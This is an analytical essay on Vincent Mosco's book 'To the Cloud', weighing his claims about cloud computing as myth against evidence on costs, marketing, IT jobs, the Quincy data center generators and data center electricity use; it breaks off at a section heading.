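# Vincent Mosco's "To the Cloud" (2014): cloud computing and big data as myth

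## The book, its author and what he means by myth

*To the Cloud: Big Data in a Turbulent World*, by Vincent Mosco, is a critical study of cloud computing and big data. Paradigm Publishers released it in 2014, and Routledge issued its own edition in 2015. Cloud computing means storing and processing data, and running software, on remote computers that customers rent on demand, usually from a large company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Mosco argues that marketing has turned this rather dull arrangement into a myth. He says people who believe the myth overlook the pollution, concentrated ownership, surveillance and lost jobs that come with cloud computing, and come to accept a narrow idea of knowledge.

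Mosco (1948–2024) grew up in Manhattan's Little Italy and took a doctorate in sociology at Harvard in 1975 under Daniel Bell, author of *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society*. Fuchs, in *Vincent Mosco's Critical-Humanist Political Economy of Communication*, credits him with helping to establish the political economy of communication, the study of how ownership, markets, labor and state power shape media and information technology. From 1984 he worked mainly in Canada, at Queen's University and Carleton University. He also held research posts at the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy and the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, according to the University of Oregon's notice for his talk *After the Internet*.

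His 1982 book *Pushbutton Fantasies* was about videotex, an earlier system that sent information from central computers over telephone lines to screens in people's homes. Promoters promised that households would shop, bank, study and work without leaving the living room. Mosco replied, in Fuchs's summary, that companies were using the system to measure and market their audiences, and that the gap between the information rich and the information poor was growing. Much of *To the Cloud* answers promoters' promises in the same way, and Mosco himself calls videotex "the cloud of its time".

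### Cloud computing and big data

Anyone who reads mail in Gmail, plays music from Apple's iCloud or buys a Kindle book from Amazon uses cloud computing. So does a company that keeps its customer database with Salesforce, which runs such databases for other firms. The data are stored in a data center, a building full of linked servers with the power, cooling and backup equipment they need, so the user's own device doesn't need to be powerful. Slee, who had worked in software for 20 years, writes in *Storm Warnings*, a review of the book, that Amazon was the first to realize it could rent out the infrastructure it used to run its own business.

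Mosco writes that "there is no generally accepted definition of cloud computing", a line that Silverstein quotes in his review, *To the Cloud*. This understates what was available, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already had an official definition. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five essential characteristics. Customers can get computing resources without asking the provider's staff (on-demand self-service), and they can connect over a network from many kinds of device (broad network access). The provider shares one pool of machines among many customers (resource pooling), capacity grows and shrinks quickly (rapid elasticity), and a meter records what each customer uses (measured service). A toy shop can therefore rent fifty servers for December and return them in January, which would be hard to do with servers it had bought.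 Mosco's own list of characteristics is nearly the same, so his argument does not rest on an unusual definition.

Providers sell cloud services at three levels, which Sullivan (2014) sets out in his review of the book. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents storage and processing power and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the customer brings an application it has written or acquired, and the provider supplies the environment to run it. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as Gmail or Salesforce. The more the provider does, the less remains for the customer's technical staff, which is why Mosco worries about IT jobs.

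Clouds also differ in who may use them. A public cloud is open to anyone who pays, which Mosco calls "a rather limited meaning" of the word public. He describes private clouds as services sold only to select customers who want their data "gated and secure". The industry usually uses the term more narrowly, for machines reserved for one organization, sometimes in its own building. A hybrid cloud combines the two, so a hospital might keep patient records on private machines and run its website on public ones.

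Big data, the other half of the book's subject, is the analysis of very large, mostly quantitative data sets to make predictions, chiefly by looking for correlations. A retailer that compares millions of orders may find that people who buy one product tend to buy another, and can recommend the second without knowing why the two are linked. Mosco treats big data and the cloud together because the data are mostly stored in the cloud. He is rather vague about whether the cloud made this kind of analysis possible or only made it cheaper and more common.

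### The argument and the plan of the book

Mosco calls the cloud and big data "engines that power informational capitalism" and says that they favor one way of knowing over others. In Litwin Books' *Interview with Vincent Mosco about his new book*, he listed the harms: a few companies gain power, data centers damage the environment, surveillance becomes easier, IT workers lose jobs, and analysts stop valuing theory and history. He did not want to abolish the cloud, and thought it could widen access to information and even help with democratic planning if it were strictly regulated and run as a public utility.

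Mosco introduces the subject in the first of five chapters and argues for taking its hype seriously. In chapter 2 he traces the cloud back to the computer utility, the 1950s idea of supplying computing to everyone, like water or electricity, and surveys the leading firms. Chapter 3 covers how the cloud is sold through what he calls the circuit of promotion: advertisements, blogs, consultants' reports, lobbying and trade shows that repeat one another's claims. Chapter 4, "Dark Clouds", covers the environment, privacy and security, and work. In the last chapter he attacks digital positivism, his name for the belief that quantitative data and correlation are enough for knowledge, then turns to clouds in literature and art, from a comedy by Aristophanes to David Mitchell's novel *Cloud Atlas*.

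The Litwin Books interviewer told Mosco that concentrated power, environmental damage and lost privacy seemed to belong to the internet in general as much as to cloud computing. Mosco began his answer with "Correct", and said that the cloud "deepens and extends longstanding problems". Having conceded this, he has to show that the cloud makes these problems worse than they were when companies kept servers on their own premises, and evidence that data centers burn diesel or that spies read mail isn't enough to show that. On some points, such as electricity, the comparison might favor the cloud.

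### The digital sublime

The word "myth" links the chapter on selling to the chapter on harms, and Mosco does not use it simply to mean a false claim. He had worked out his meaning a decade earlier in a conference paper, *From Here to Banality* (Mosco, 2002). The paper starts from the eighteenth-century writer Edmund Burke, who contrasted the sublime, an experience that overwhelms and lifts us, with the "stale, unaffecting familiarity" of ordinary things. In 1964 Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, applied the idea to machines. He used the phrase "the rhetoric of the technological sublime" for praise of progress that sweeps aside every misgiving and contradiction.

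David Nye, a historian of technology, asked how awe differs when people made the thing that inspires it. In a passage that Fuchs quotes, Nye says that nature overwhelms the imagination until reason prevails. A railroad or a dam is already a work of reason, so the spectator's awe is partly awe at human power, which he feels he shares. Nye also found fears of individual powerlessness alongside this exaltation.

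In *The Digital Sublime* (2004), Mosco applied the idea to computers. He uses "the digital sublime" to mean the awe that gives computer communication a transcendent role beyond its everyday uses. In a review of the book, Wegenstein identifies its three central myths: that computer networks would end history, geography and politics as people had known them.

Mosco's main evidence is that people had made similar claims about earlier technologies. In the 1920s *The New Republic* praised radio for doing away with political middlemen. By 1927 the same magazine complained that radio "turns to propaganda as easily as the aeroplane turns to bombing". Awe at the telephone wore off quickly too. Americans who first saw one in the 1890s still spoke of it with wonder in the sociologist Claude Fischer's interviews, while people born a few years later said that telephones were "no big deal". Yet according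 to Mosco, electricity had its greatest material effect after people had stopped noticing it. He put the cloud of 2014 in its "magical sublime phase", in which grand visions distract people from the slower and duller consequences.

Mosco argues that hype is worth studying because people act on it. In *To the Cloud* he says that successful stories become common sense, "the bedrock of seemingly unchallengeable beliefs" about technology in general. His 2002 paper gave the dot-com crash as an example. Faith in the market helped bring about telecommunications deregulation, companies then inflated their forecasts of demand, and about 500,000 American telecommunications jobs disappeared. Others believed that any new network would attract customers, but a government report of September 2002 found that many families who could get fast internet saw no reason to pay extra for it.

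This is suggestive but not conclusive. Mosco does not separate the effect of the stories from that of fraud or easy money. Most American households also did eventually buy broadband, so one of the promises he counts as failed now looks merely premature.

### Does a myth have to be false?

Readers differ on what Mosco means by myth. Fuchs presents the myths as fictitious, untrue and popular stories, and reads *The Digital Sublime* as a critique of ideology. Buchanan (2014), in a review of *To the Cloud*, says Mosco stresses that myths are not "wrong-headed falsehoods".

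Mosco's own definitions of myth are closer to Buchanan's reading. In 2002 he wrote of myths "not just as false statements but as living transcendent stories". In the 2004 book he borrowed the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's line that myths "are neither true nor false, but living or dead", as quoted in a review on IFTF's blog, *The Digital Sublime*. But Fuchs's reading also has some support. "Not just as false statements" allows for myths being false, and the 2004 book also calls them "seductive tales containing promises unfulfilled or even unfulfillable". In *To the Cloud* Mosco says outright that visions of boundless prosperity are no more accurate than the old promise that radio would bring world peace. The fairest reading is that a story can be a myth whether or not it is accurate, and that Mosco expects the one about the cloud to be mostly inaccurate.

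This definition is hard to argue with, which is a weakness. If a company moved its records to Amazon and halved its costs, Mosco could agree that it had and still call the cloud a myth. It would count against him if the advertisements and reports had mostly promised cheaper storage and fewer machines to repair, because the story would then be only a sales pitch, with nothing transcendent in it. It would also count against him if buyers had ignored the grand claims and decided on price and reliability, because the myth would then be dead in MacIntyre's sense, however often consultants repeated it.

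The IFTF reviewer made a criticism close to this second point about *The Digital Sublime*. The reviewer objected that Mosco had read pundits and public intellectuals such as Nicholas Negroponte and Francis Fukuyama, but that users bring a myth to life. The objection seems right to me as a matter of method, and it also applies to *To the Cloud*. A study of advertisements shows what sellers said, but showing that anybody believed them requires evidence about buyers. Whether the promises came true is a separate question, which can be tested with evidence about costs, electricity and jobs.

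*To the Cloud* corrects one fault of its predecessor, in which, Wegenstein had observed, Mosco saw no need to examine the material side of digital technology. By 2014 he was collecting pictures of data centers and had been struck by the contrast between real clouds and these "endlessly bland warehouses." In *The Two Marxes*, Mosco describes two traditions he wanted to combine. Leo Marx was interested in technology as sublime, while Karl Marx treated it as dynamic but banal, an approach from which scholars went on to study class domination and resistance. Chapter 3 of *To the Cloud* draws more on Leo, and chapter 4 more on Karl.

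### Reception, and whether the book was the first

The library review journal *Choice* named *To the Cloud* an Outstanding Academic Title for 2014, one of 690 on that year's list (Choice, 2015). Buchanan thought that every communication scholar should read the book. Sullivan called it an "excellent, highly readable overview" and a needed counterweight to the industry's rhetoric, and he ranked the account of the cloud's physical and social toll among its strongest parts. The subtitle of Slee's review also refers to the cloud's "hidden environmental and human costs". But Sullivan wrote that the connection between the book's literary readings and computing "seems forced", and Silverstein, who otherwise admired the book, found the readings possibly "a bit extraneous".

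Mosco told Litwin Books that his was "the first critical examination of cloud computing" to get beyond a promotional tone. The claim is wrong as stated, because Seb Franklin published "Cloud Control, or The Network as Medium" in the journal *Cultural Politics* in 2012. Othold, in *Weather or Not*, quotes Franklin's central charge of a "contradiction between technical materiality and conceptual immateriality", which is very close to Mosco's complaint about bland warehouses and heavenly names. Othold also lists a 2011 article by Sean Cubitt, Robert Hassan and Ingrid Volkmer among works that stress the cloud's material side. Franklin had also used Aristophanes to discuss the cloud before Mosco did, as had consultants at McKinsey in 2009.

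The essay "Captives of the Cloud", in the art journal e-flux, is even closer to Mosco's politics. The latest events it covers date from 2012, before Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency. It describes a dispersed internet being replaced by central storage "handled and owned by a handful of corporations", and argues that American law reaches data that US companies keep abroad. Mosco's claim therefore holds only for the breadth of his book. Franklin wrote about a metaphor and the e-flux essay covers jurisdiction and surveillance, while Mosco
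 brought diesel generators, IT jobs, spying, advertising and the theory of knowledge into one argument. This makes the publisher's phrase, "the first thorough analysis", more accurate than his own.

Since Mosco's book, Holt has traced, in *Cloud Policy*, a century of American regulation of the pipelines, platforms and data centers that make up the cloud. Othold cites Mosco for the shifts in power that follow when data become centralized, but doubts that critics should stop at the mismatch between name and machinery. In his view, a vague word can also lead people to new practices. His example is "fog computing", in which nearby devices such as cars and traffic lights share processing instead of waiting for a distant data center. The engineers who proposed it chose the name because fog is "a cloud close to the ground". But they also had a practical reason to want shorter delays, and Othold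 grants that they probably liked the name partly because it was catchy.

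## Why organizations moved to the cloud: marketing, savings and IT jobs

Mosco grants that companies may also have had practical reasons for moving to the cloud. In his interview with Litwin Books, he said that companies and governments were coming to recognize "the cost savings in cloud computing". He disagrees with the promoters about how much of the move those savings explain, and how much advertisers and consultants brought about by telling buyers a good story.

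### The case for renting

*A View of Cloud Computing* (Armbrust and colleagues, 2010) makes the economic case well. A company that owns its servers has to buy enough for its busiest day, and for many services the peak is two to ten times the average. Most of that capacity is usually idle, and the paper cites estimates that ordinary data centers used only 5 to 20 percent of it. A cloud provider can keep more of its machines working because it shares them among many customers whose busy days differ. Very large data centers also cut the cost of electricity, network capacity, operations, software and hardware by a factor of five to seven. The customer doesn't have to buy machines and can add servers within minutes.

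An invented example shows why this matters to a firm with a short busy season. A shop that sells school uniforms online needs 100 servers for the four weeks before term starts and 10 for the other 48 weeks. A server costs $20 a week to own, including power and staff, or $50 a week to rent. The shop would have to pay for 100 servers all year if it owned them, but for only 880 server-weeks (10 × 48 plus 100 × 4) if it rented. The table compares the shop with a firm that needs 100 servers every week.

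| Yearly cost (illustrative) | Uniform shop | Firm with steady demand |
|---|---|---|
| Own every server | $104,000 | $104,000 |
| Rent every server | $44,000 | $260,000 |
| Own 10, rent the rest when needed | $28,400 | $244,400 |

Renting cuts the shop's costs by more than half, even though each rented server costs two and a half times as much as an owned one. The steady firm would spend more by renting at these prices. The shop spends the least if it owns the 10 servers it always needs and rents another 90 for the rush, an arrangement called a hybrid cloud.

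Renting also helps when demand is unpredictable. Animoto, an online service, needed 50 servers when it opened to Facebook users and 3,500 three days later. It could not have kept up with its own machines, because buying and installing them can take weeks. Renting 1,000 servers for an hour costs no more than renting one for 1,000 hours, so a company can finish a six-week calculation in an hour if the work can be divided evenly among the servers. Similarly, Mosco reports in his 2016 paper, *After the Internet*, that genomics projects took six weeks in the cloud and six months on university servers.

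The savings were real but limited. An analysis published by CSIAC, a US Defense Department information center, showed that pooling does little good when customers' peaks in demand coincide. If every customer sold school uniforms, the provider would need enough machines for all of them in the same four weeks. Armbrust and colleagues also leave most private clouds out of their argument, because a medium-sized data center gets only some of the savings. They think sellers who claimed all the benefits for such data centers caused much of the confusion about the cloud. Larry Ellison, then head of the software company Oracle, complained that the industry had redefined cloud computing "to include everything that we already do".

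### The circuit of promotion

Chapter 3 of *To the Cloud* is about how the cloud was oversold. In 2010 IBM pitched a "smart cloud" to corporate decision makers, and Microsoft aimed its "To the Cloud" campaign at consumers and small businesses. Salesforce bought two expensive spots in the 2011 Super Bowl, featuring the singer will.i.am and an animated character called Chatty, "the magical cloud". Apple called its online service .mac and then .me before settling on iCloud. Mosco credits these campaigns with first making the cloud widely known.

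It is unclear whether the television ads sold much. OpenView's *Cloud computing and the Super Bowl* (2011) described the Salesforce spots as "probably the least memorable" of the game. At about the same time, a consultant wrote in E-Commerce Times that the cloud had already won acceptance with "minimal traditional marketing". By his figures, Amazon's cloud business had brought in about $750 million with little advertising, and Salesforce had passed $1 billion with only occasional advertising. He had bet his own firm on the idea, so he was hardly neutral, but ads shown in February 2011 can't explain sales made in 2009.

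Mosco's reply, a good one, is that advertising was only one part of the circuit. PRovoke Media's *Leading the charge to Cloud 2* describes Salesforce's 2010 publicity campaign, which placed articles in the technology press and in *Fortune*, including one headed "The end of Microsoft". The campaign also included Salesforce's own events in San Jose, London and Tokyo, and outside conferences, one of them run by Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on which technology to buy. Less than a month after the Super Bowl, Salesforce (2011) expected more than 4,000 people at a free event in New York with 45 industry partners. These articles and events were not traditional advertising, but they reached people who buy software for a living.

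In Mosco's account, blogs and newsletters link the different forms of cloud marketing. Reports from Gartner, McKinsey, Deloitte and Forrester are expensive, but hundreds of blogs repeat their main findings and advise salespeople on how to answer critics. A manager can therefore come across the same consultant's forecast several times, which can make it look like general agreement.

Mosco says that the leading consultants' reports were all "massively optimistic" except an early one, which its own publisher nullified with a later report. The description fits a 2009 McKinsey document by Will Forrest. InfoQ's *Clearing the Air on Cloud Computing* (2009), a news item that shares the document's title, reports the document's warning that some claims had led people to "irrational exuberance". Forrest calculated that Amazon's servers could cost 150 percent more than a company's own. CloudPundit's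 *McKinsey on cloud computing* (2009) objected that he had used one "typical" cost for data centers, although real costs vary enormously with size, and had simply assumed that the cloud would save 10 percent of labor. The research firm RedMonk accepted the math but thought that the numbers "fail to tell the story".

The uniform shop in the example pays a premium of 150 percent and still saves money. Forrest and Armbrust could therefore both be right, about different customers. McKinsey has since changed its message. On its *Cloud Insights* page it now puts the business value at stake at $3 trillion, and Forrest appears in a video about the cloud's "trillion-dollar prize". This fits Mosco's suspicion that consultants drum up business from the industries they cover. It would also make sense if McKinsey had changed its mind as the services improved.

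The other consultants were less uniform than Mosco says. In 2009 Gartner placed cloud computing at the "peak of inflated expectations" on its Hype Cycle, a chart of how enthusiasm for new technologies rises and falls. siliconindia's *Cloud computing IT industry’s latest hype* reports Gartner's view that the hype was "deafening". A year later Newman (2010), in *IDC and Gartner Look at Cloud From Two Sides*, found the research firm IDC very enthusiastic about the cloud and Gartner much less so. Even Deloitte's report, by Hagel and Brown, is subtitled *Storms on the Horizon* and mentions "many limitations and challenges". Mosco could answer that such warnings are mostly about timing. As O'Reilly's *Insanity or Inevitability?* explains, the Hype Cycle ends in "eventual realism", so a buyer who believes it will wait a year or two and then buy. Still, Gartner did warn the managers who read it in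 2009 that people were exaggerating.

International bodies and lobbyists also promoted the cloud. Mosco concentrates on a report from the World Economic Forum, best known for its yearly meeting of business and political leaders at Davos, and argues that such reports make the cloud look legitimate to governments. The forum could be close to the industry. Its *Exploring the Future of Cloud Computing* lists two contributors from the forum and three from Accenture, a consulting firm that owned a joint venture with Microsoft. On lobbying, Fink, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Community Informatics*, takes from it that cloud companies were using every available means to resist regulation as a utility.

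### What the advertisements cannot show

Tracing these links shows what sellers thought would persuade people, who repeated whom, and which subjects sellers preferred to leave out. In a review for *Democratic Communiqué*, Popescu called the contrast between this chapter and the one on the cloud's harms part of the book's "critical payoff". Buchanan describes a campaign that won over "even hard-headed skeptics in business and government", which goes further than the evidence because Mosco again studied mostly sellers.

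The limited evidence about buyers suggests they were rather cautious. Fortune's *A kinder gentler cloud* (2009) describes a survey of more than 500 executives. Some 62 percent planned to use more cloud software in the next year, but about 80 percent of US enterprises intended to keep vital information on their own servers and send only basic work outside. Avanade, the joint venture of Microsoft and Accenture, paid for the survey and had little reason to play down enthusiasm for the cloud, though it may have been happy to sell hybrid clouds.

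Later research points to practical causes as well. In VoxEU's *Cloud computing and firm growth*, the economists DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis use the arrival of fast fiber broadband to predict which British firms adopted cloud services. Their method depends on firms having waited for a good enough connection, which marketing could not provide. Haltiwanger, Kroff and colleagues (2022) used a US government survey of over 300,000 firms about five technologies, including the cloud, and found adoption concentrated among large firms and young ones. Young firms gain most from not having to buy servers, though they may also be the keenest to try new technology.

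Popescu notes a related gap in the book, which traces the aspirations behind the cloud back to the 1950s but gives no matching history of the technologies that made it possible. She names virtualization, software that divides one physical computer into several separate ones so that strangers can share a machine without seeing each other's data. Without that history, marketing is bound to look more important than it was. Savings seem to explain which firms moved and when better than marketing does. Marketing may explain why so few of them asked about the drawbacks, but Mosco does not test this.

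### A metaphor, or an old business that came back?

Tung-Hui Hu, a former network engineer who became an English professor, puts even more weight on the word "cloud" than Mosco does. In *A Prehistory of the Cloud* he treats it as the latest in a series of metaphors for a perfect network that is always connected and never fails. Driscoll (2016), in *Cloudy With a Chance of Dystopia*, explains that for Hu the cloud is set apart by the way it hides its material cost behind each user's feeling of freedom, rather than by its technology. Hu traces that feeling to time-sharing, a 1960s system in which dozens of people at separate terminals used one large computer. The computer served one person while another was thinking, so each felt in control of the whole machine. Each also had a username and password, which let the operator keep accounts. Hu concludes that the cloud "produces users rather than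 publics", meaning that people who share the same machines never see that they have interests in common.

This adds something missing from Mosco's account, because it locates the myth in ordinary use. A person who has never seen a Salesforce advertisement still logs in every day to an account that looks private. Driscoll complains that the metaphor is not clearly defined, so "the cloud" soon means digital culture in general. He also thinks Hu treats a billion Facebook users as if they were all doing much the same thing.

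The history that Driscoll tells alongside Hu's argument favors a plainer explanation, which is price. In 1965 Robert Fano and Fernando Corbató of MIT predicted a computer utility. Companies such as Tymshare did well in the 1970s by selling computer time over the telephone, but cheap desktop computers ruined them in the mid-1980s. The business returned in 2006 under the name cloud computing. If a story about computing as a utility had been enough to attract customers, Tymshare's should have stayed, but they left when owning a computer became cheaper than renting one.

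The columnist in E-Commerce Times recalls that technology companies tried to sell "utility computing" after the dot-com crash, around 2001, and failed. He blames complicated, costly products, and says that Salesforce and Amazon succeeded with simpler and cheaper ones. Mosco could reply that "cloud" was also a far better name, though the columnist had thought it one of the worst terms ever invented. The products and the name changed at about the same time, so the episode doesn't show which change explains the later success.

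### Did the savings come from IT workers?

Mosco thinks that much of the saving comes from employing fewer technical staff. When a company shrinks or closes its IT department, work that used to resemble a craft moves to a few data centers run like factories. Mosco writes, in a sentence Sullivan quotes, that the cloud "deepens and extends opportunities to eliminate jobs and restructure the workforce".

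In *After the Internet*, Mosco quotes a Gartner researcher who said in 2011 that the long-run purpose of IT "is not to support the human workforce – it is to replace it". Gartner also reported that chief information officers considered their data centers and software "grossly inefficient" and in need of rationalizing over the next ten years. The firm expected the people who ran them to "be rationalized in significant numbers along the way". It added that India, which then dominated technology outsourcing, would suffer too. Mosco also cites early studies in which companies that moved to the cloud saved 15 to 20 percent of their IT budgets.

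That last figure does not quite support his argument. By his own account, companies made these savings "even with limited downsizing of IT departments", so most of the money must have come from somewhere else. He evidently means that the savings will grow once the layoffs begin. That may be right, but Armbrust and colleagues give reasons to expect large savings even without layoffs, since electricity, network capacity and hardware also cost less for a big data center.

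Mosco is more careful about the total number of jobs. He acknowledges the temptation to dismiss warnings of mass unemployment from computers, since people have made them since the 1940s. He says employment has followed economic growth much more closely than it has followed computerization, and he expects new work in building data centers, analyzing data and maintaining networked devices. But he also cites a 2013 estimate that almost half of American workers were at high risk of losing their jobs to automation, and adds that the trend is clear "whatever the precise share". The estimate covers automation in general, so it provides little evidence about who loses work when a company rents its servers.

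Mosco's account of labor also extends well beyond IT departments. Buchanan notes that Mosco covers the tens of millions of people who build and service the machines, and that he treats strikes along this supply chain as a risk to the cloud itself. Fink highlights Mosco's reporting on how workers around the world are organizing. By 2016 Mosco had added Mechanical Turk, Amazon's service for assigning tiny tasks to online workers who are paid per task. Counting jobs in IT departments leaves out all these workers, who more often face bad pay and conditions than unemployment.

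Promoters said that the cloud would create IT jobs. InternetNews' *Does Cloud Computing Stimulate IT Hiring?* reports a Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 2,000 IT decision makers, 54 percent of whom said they were hiring more because of the cloud's popularity. IDC also forecast job growth, and eWeek's *Cloud Computing Services Will Generate IT Jobs* pointed out that Microsoft badly needed businesses to adopt the cloud. These surveys and forecasts are as much a part of the circuit of promotion as advertisements are.

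Independent studies are more useful, though none is conclusive. DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis used British data from 2008, 2013 and 2015 and found that cloud adoption raised employment by roughly 28 percent a year in firms that were under five years old at the start, and by 15 percent in older ones. Firms that adopted the cloud also invested less in their own IT equipment and software. The employment effects are very large, and they depend on the assumption that fast broadband helped firms grow only by letting them use the cloud, when it probably helped in other ways too. The figures also cover all employees, so employment would still rise at a firm that closed its IT department and hired a larger number of salespeople.

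MIT Sloan quotes Wang Jin of MIT, who studied American companies, as finding a positive effect of the cloud on firms' performance that "grows over time", and contrasts his research with the vendor-backed case studies that executives had relied on before. The working paper *Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* reports productivity gains among US public firms and describes them as likely to be causal. DeStefano and his colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect on labor productivity, because sales and employment rose about equally. The American study measures firms' investment in the cloud by the workers they try to hire, which helps identify adopters but is a poor way to learn whether they dismissed anyone.

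Official figures for system administrators, who run an organization's servers and networks, come closest to a test. In *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 331,500 such jobs in 2024 and projected a 4 percent fall by 2034. It gave three reasons: software developers were taking over some of the work, companies were outsourcing some to network providers, and administrators were automating their own routine tasks. Mosco described the same kind of outsourcing. According to The Stack, the bureau had predicted 2 percent growth before its projections for 2023 to 2033 showed a decline.

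The career site Assessment.com, in a guide of the same title, relays newer projections that employment will fall 4.1 percent, from 323,600 jobs in 2025 to 310,400 in 2035. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the occupation lost nearly 8,000 jobs in a single year, much faster than either projection implies. Even so, more than 300,000 administrators had work in 2025, 14 years after Gartner said the old IT department had ten years left. Their median pay was $99,130. Mosco was right that this occupation would shrink, but his phrase to Litwin Books, "massive threat", looks too strong.

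By contrast, TechInformed reports that the bureau expects computer and mathematical occupations as a whole to grow by 7 percent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3.5 percent for all jobs in the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026). The cloud's promoters cannot attribute all of this growth to the cloud, because the bureau attributes much of the new demand to artificial intelligence. It expects the number of data scientists to rise by 35 percent, with AI among the causes. AI may also be eliminating some administrators' jobs, and The Stack says that the bureau mentioned AI when it lowered its forecast. The bureau has begun to sort occupations by their exposure to AI, but it warns that these categories do not distinguish jobs that AI would replace from jobs it would help people do. A fall in administrators' jobs after 2023 is therefore weaker evidence about the cloud than the same fall would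 have been in 2014.

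## Data centers and the few companies that own them

Companies moved computing out of their IT departments and into far larger data centers. Mosco objects to how these centers affect their surroundings and to the fact that a few companies own most of them.

A server turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. Thousands of servers in one hall would soon overheat if the cooling stopped, so the operator pays for electricity both to run the servers and to cool them. It can't switch them off at night, because a hospital may need a patient's records at 3 a.m. If the grid fails, batteries or flywheels (heavy spinning wheels that store energy) keep the servers going until diesel engines start. Operators test the engines regularly, which produces some exhaust even in a year without a power cut. Mosco told Litwin Books that all these backup systems were "environmentally dangerous", though flywheels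 don't seem to pollute.

### Microsoft's generators in Quincy

Mosco's example is Quincy, a farm town of about 6,000 people in Washington State. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Catches Flak over Pollution Charges at Wash. Datacenter* (2012) describes a Microsoft building there the size of ten football fields, in an area with hydropower from the Columbia River. As Sullivan retells the story from the book, Microsoft polluted the air by running its ten-foot-tall backup generators for more than 3,000 hours in 2010. The New York Times put the figure at 3,615 hours, compared with 65 at a nearby Yahoo data center.

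Miller (2012) explains in *Amid Scrutiny, Cleaner Generators Arrive in Quincy* that 3,615 hours was the combined running time of all the generators, and that Microsoft's permit allowed 4,256. The company's first permit covered 24 engines. If it used them equally, each ran for about 150 hours, or a little over six days.

Six days is still a lot of use for emergency generators in a town where the power rarely fails. The same data center reported only 2.6 hours of unplanned outages between 2008 and 2017. Microsoft said it needed the generators while it set up new space with a modular design it hadn't used before. According to Data Center Knowledge, experts told the Times they found this confusing, because operators can normally expand a data center without disconnecting it from the grid. eWeek, citing the same investigation, reports that Microsoft and Yahoo both overestimated how much power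 they would use, and the local utility penalized them for it. Yahoo paid nearly $95,000. Microsoft tried to escape a $210,000 penalty by deliberately wasting electricity.

The best local record is the Washington Department of Ecology's *Health Risks from Diesel Emissions in the Quincy Area* (2020). The state approved Quincy's first three data centers in 2007, two years before it began regulating diesel particles as a toxic pollutant. After Microsoft got permission to expand in 2010, residents formed a group called Microsoft Yes, Toxic Air Pollution No and appealed to a state board. Miller's *Board: No Health Threat From Quincy Generators* (2012) reports that the board upheld the permit and found the modeled emissions "far below the risk levels" for cancer and other illness. But the board thought the modeling was quite uncertain, and ordered a study of every source of diesel exhaust in the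 area.

The companies submitted that study in 2018. The department then redid much of it, partly because the companies' consultants had put some of the railroad in the wrong place. The table shows the department's results.

| Diesel particles around Quincy (pounds a year) | Data centers | All sources | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions, 2016 | 1,170 | 9,320 | 13% |
| All permitted engines installed and run as in 2016 | 2,490 | 10,640 | 23% |
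| All permitted engines run up to their legal limits | 10,020 | 18,170 | 55% |

Trucks, trains, and farm and construction equipment produced most of the rest. Even at the most exposed home in Quincy, the estimated level was in the lowest quarter for Washington communities, and air monitoring in 2018 found no large contribution from data centers.

These results do not cover 2010, the year Mosco wrote about, and they leave out 105 engines that the state approved after October 2018. They also depend on operators using far less than their permits allow. Washington lets each new project add a cancer risk of up to 10 cases per million people, but its law sets no limit on the combined risk. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Health Impact Assessment Review* (2025) accepted 13 more generators at another Quincy data center under the same test. Many projects could therefore pass individually but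 together pose a serious risk. Mosco's example is good evidence that Microsoft behaved badly and that the state began with weak rules, but it does little to show that data centers badly polluted the town.

### The 12 percent forecast

In *After the Internet*, Mosco wrote that data centers would probably consume "12 percent of the global grid" by 2017. The article he cites, Silicon UK's *The Dirty Cloud*, gives that figure for all information technology, including phones, laptops and networks. The 12 percent was also the top of Greenpeace's estimated range. The bottom was 7 percent, slightly less than the 7.4 percent Greenpeace gave for 2012.

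Mosco could have found reason for doubt in an older Greenpeace report, *Dirty Data*, which put data centers alone at 1.5 to 2 percent of world electricity in 2011, growing by 12 percent a year. Six more years of such growth would have brought them to only 3 or 4 percent of the 2011 total. They actually used less. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, put the share at around 1 percent and criticized forecasters who had assumed that energy use must rise as fast as demand for data. Their main finding, as summarized in the Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*, was that efficiency gains kept data centers' energy use roughly flat through the 2010s.

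The cloud's promoters can fairly claim some credit for saving energy. Suppose a hundred small firms each keep one server that is busy 10 percent of the time and draws 150 watts. If cooling and other overhead double the total, the firms together use 30,000 watts. A cloud provider could do the same work on 20 servers that are busy half the time and draw 250 watts each. With 10 percent overhead, it would use 5,500 watts. These numbers are invented, but 10 percent overhead is realistic for a new data center. Ecoinsite (2012) reports that Microsoft was aiming for 5 to 15 percent.

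The Litwin Books interviewer's objection that these harms belong to the internet in general is strongest for electricity, because companies' own server rooms also ran all night and usually wasted more. Mosco's reply that the cloud deepens older problems holds for electricity only if cheap rented computing led people to do much more computing than they otherwise would have. It probably did to some extent, and artificial intelligence has made his argument stronger.

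The newest figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the agency published in April 2026, estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That was 1.5 percent of world demand, according to the IEA's page on AI. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers' consumption rose by 17 percent that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3 percent. Consumption at data centers built mainly for AI rose by 50 percent, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold every year. More people are using AI, and they are using it for harder work, such as making video or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

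The agency expects data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3 percent of world demand. Even with AI, that is only a quarter of the share Mosco predicted for 13 years earlier. But the growth would vindicate some of the forecasters Masanet and his colleagues criticized for saying that energy use would triple or quadruple within a decade. *How much energy do data centers use?*, whose author co-wrote a review of 258 such estimates, gives a range of 196 to 400 terawatt-hours for 2020. If the IEA is right about 2030, consumption will have risen between 2.4 and 4.8 times. This would not refute the paper by Masanet's team, which warned against complacency, but efficiency held consumption down for only about a decade.

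### Grids, water and air

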